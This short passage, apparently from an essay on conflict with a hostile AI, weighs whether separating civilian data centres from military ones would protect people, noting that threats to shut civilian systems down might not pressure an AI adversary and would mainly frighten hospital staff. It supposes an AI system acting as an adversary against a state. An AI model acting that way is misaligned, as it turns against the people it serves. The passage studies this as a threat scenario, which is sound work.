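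The separation would be useful even if the AI adversary ignored it, because soldiers would know which data centres they could leave running. But it would protect people only if the adversary cared what happened to the civilian systems. If the adversary regarded them as the state's property, a threat to switch them off would put little pressure on it and would mainly frighten hospital staff who rely on them.
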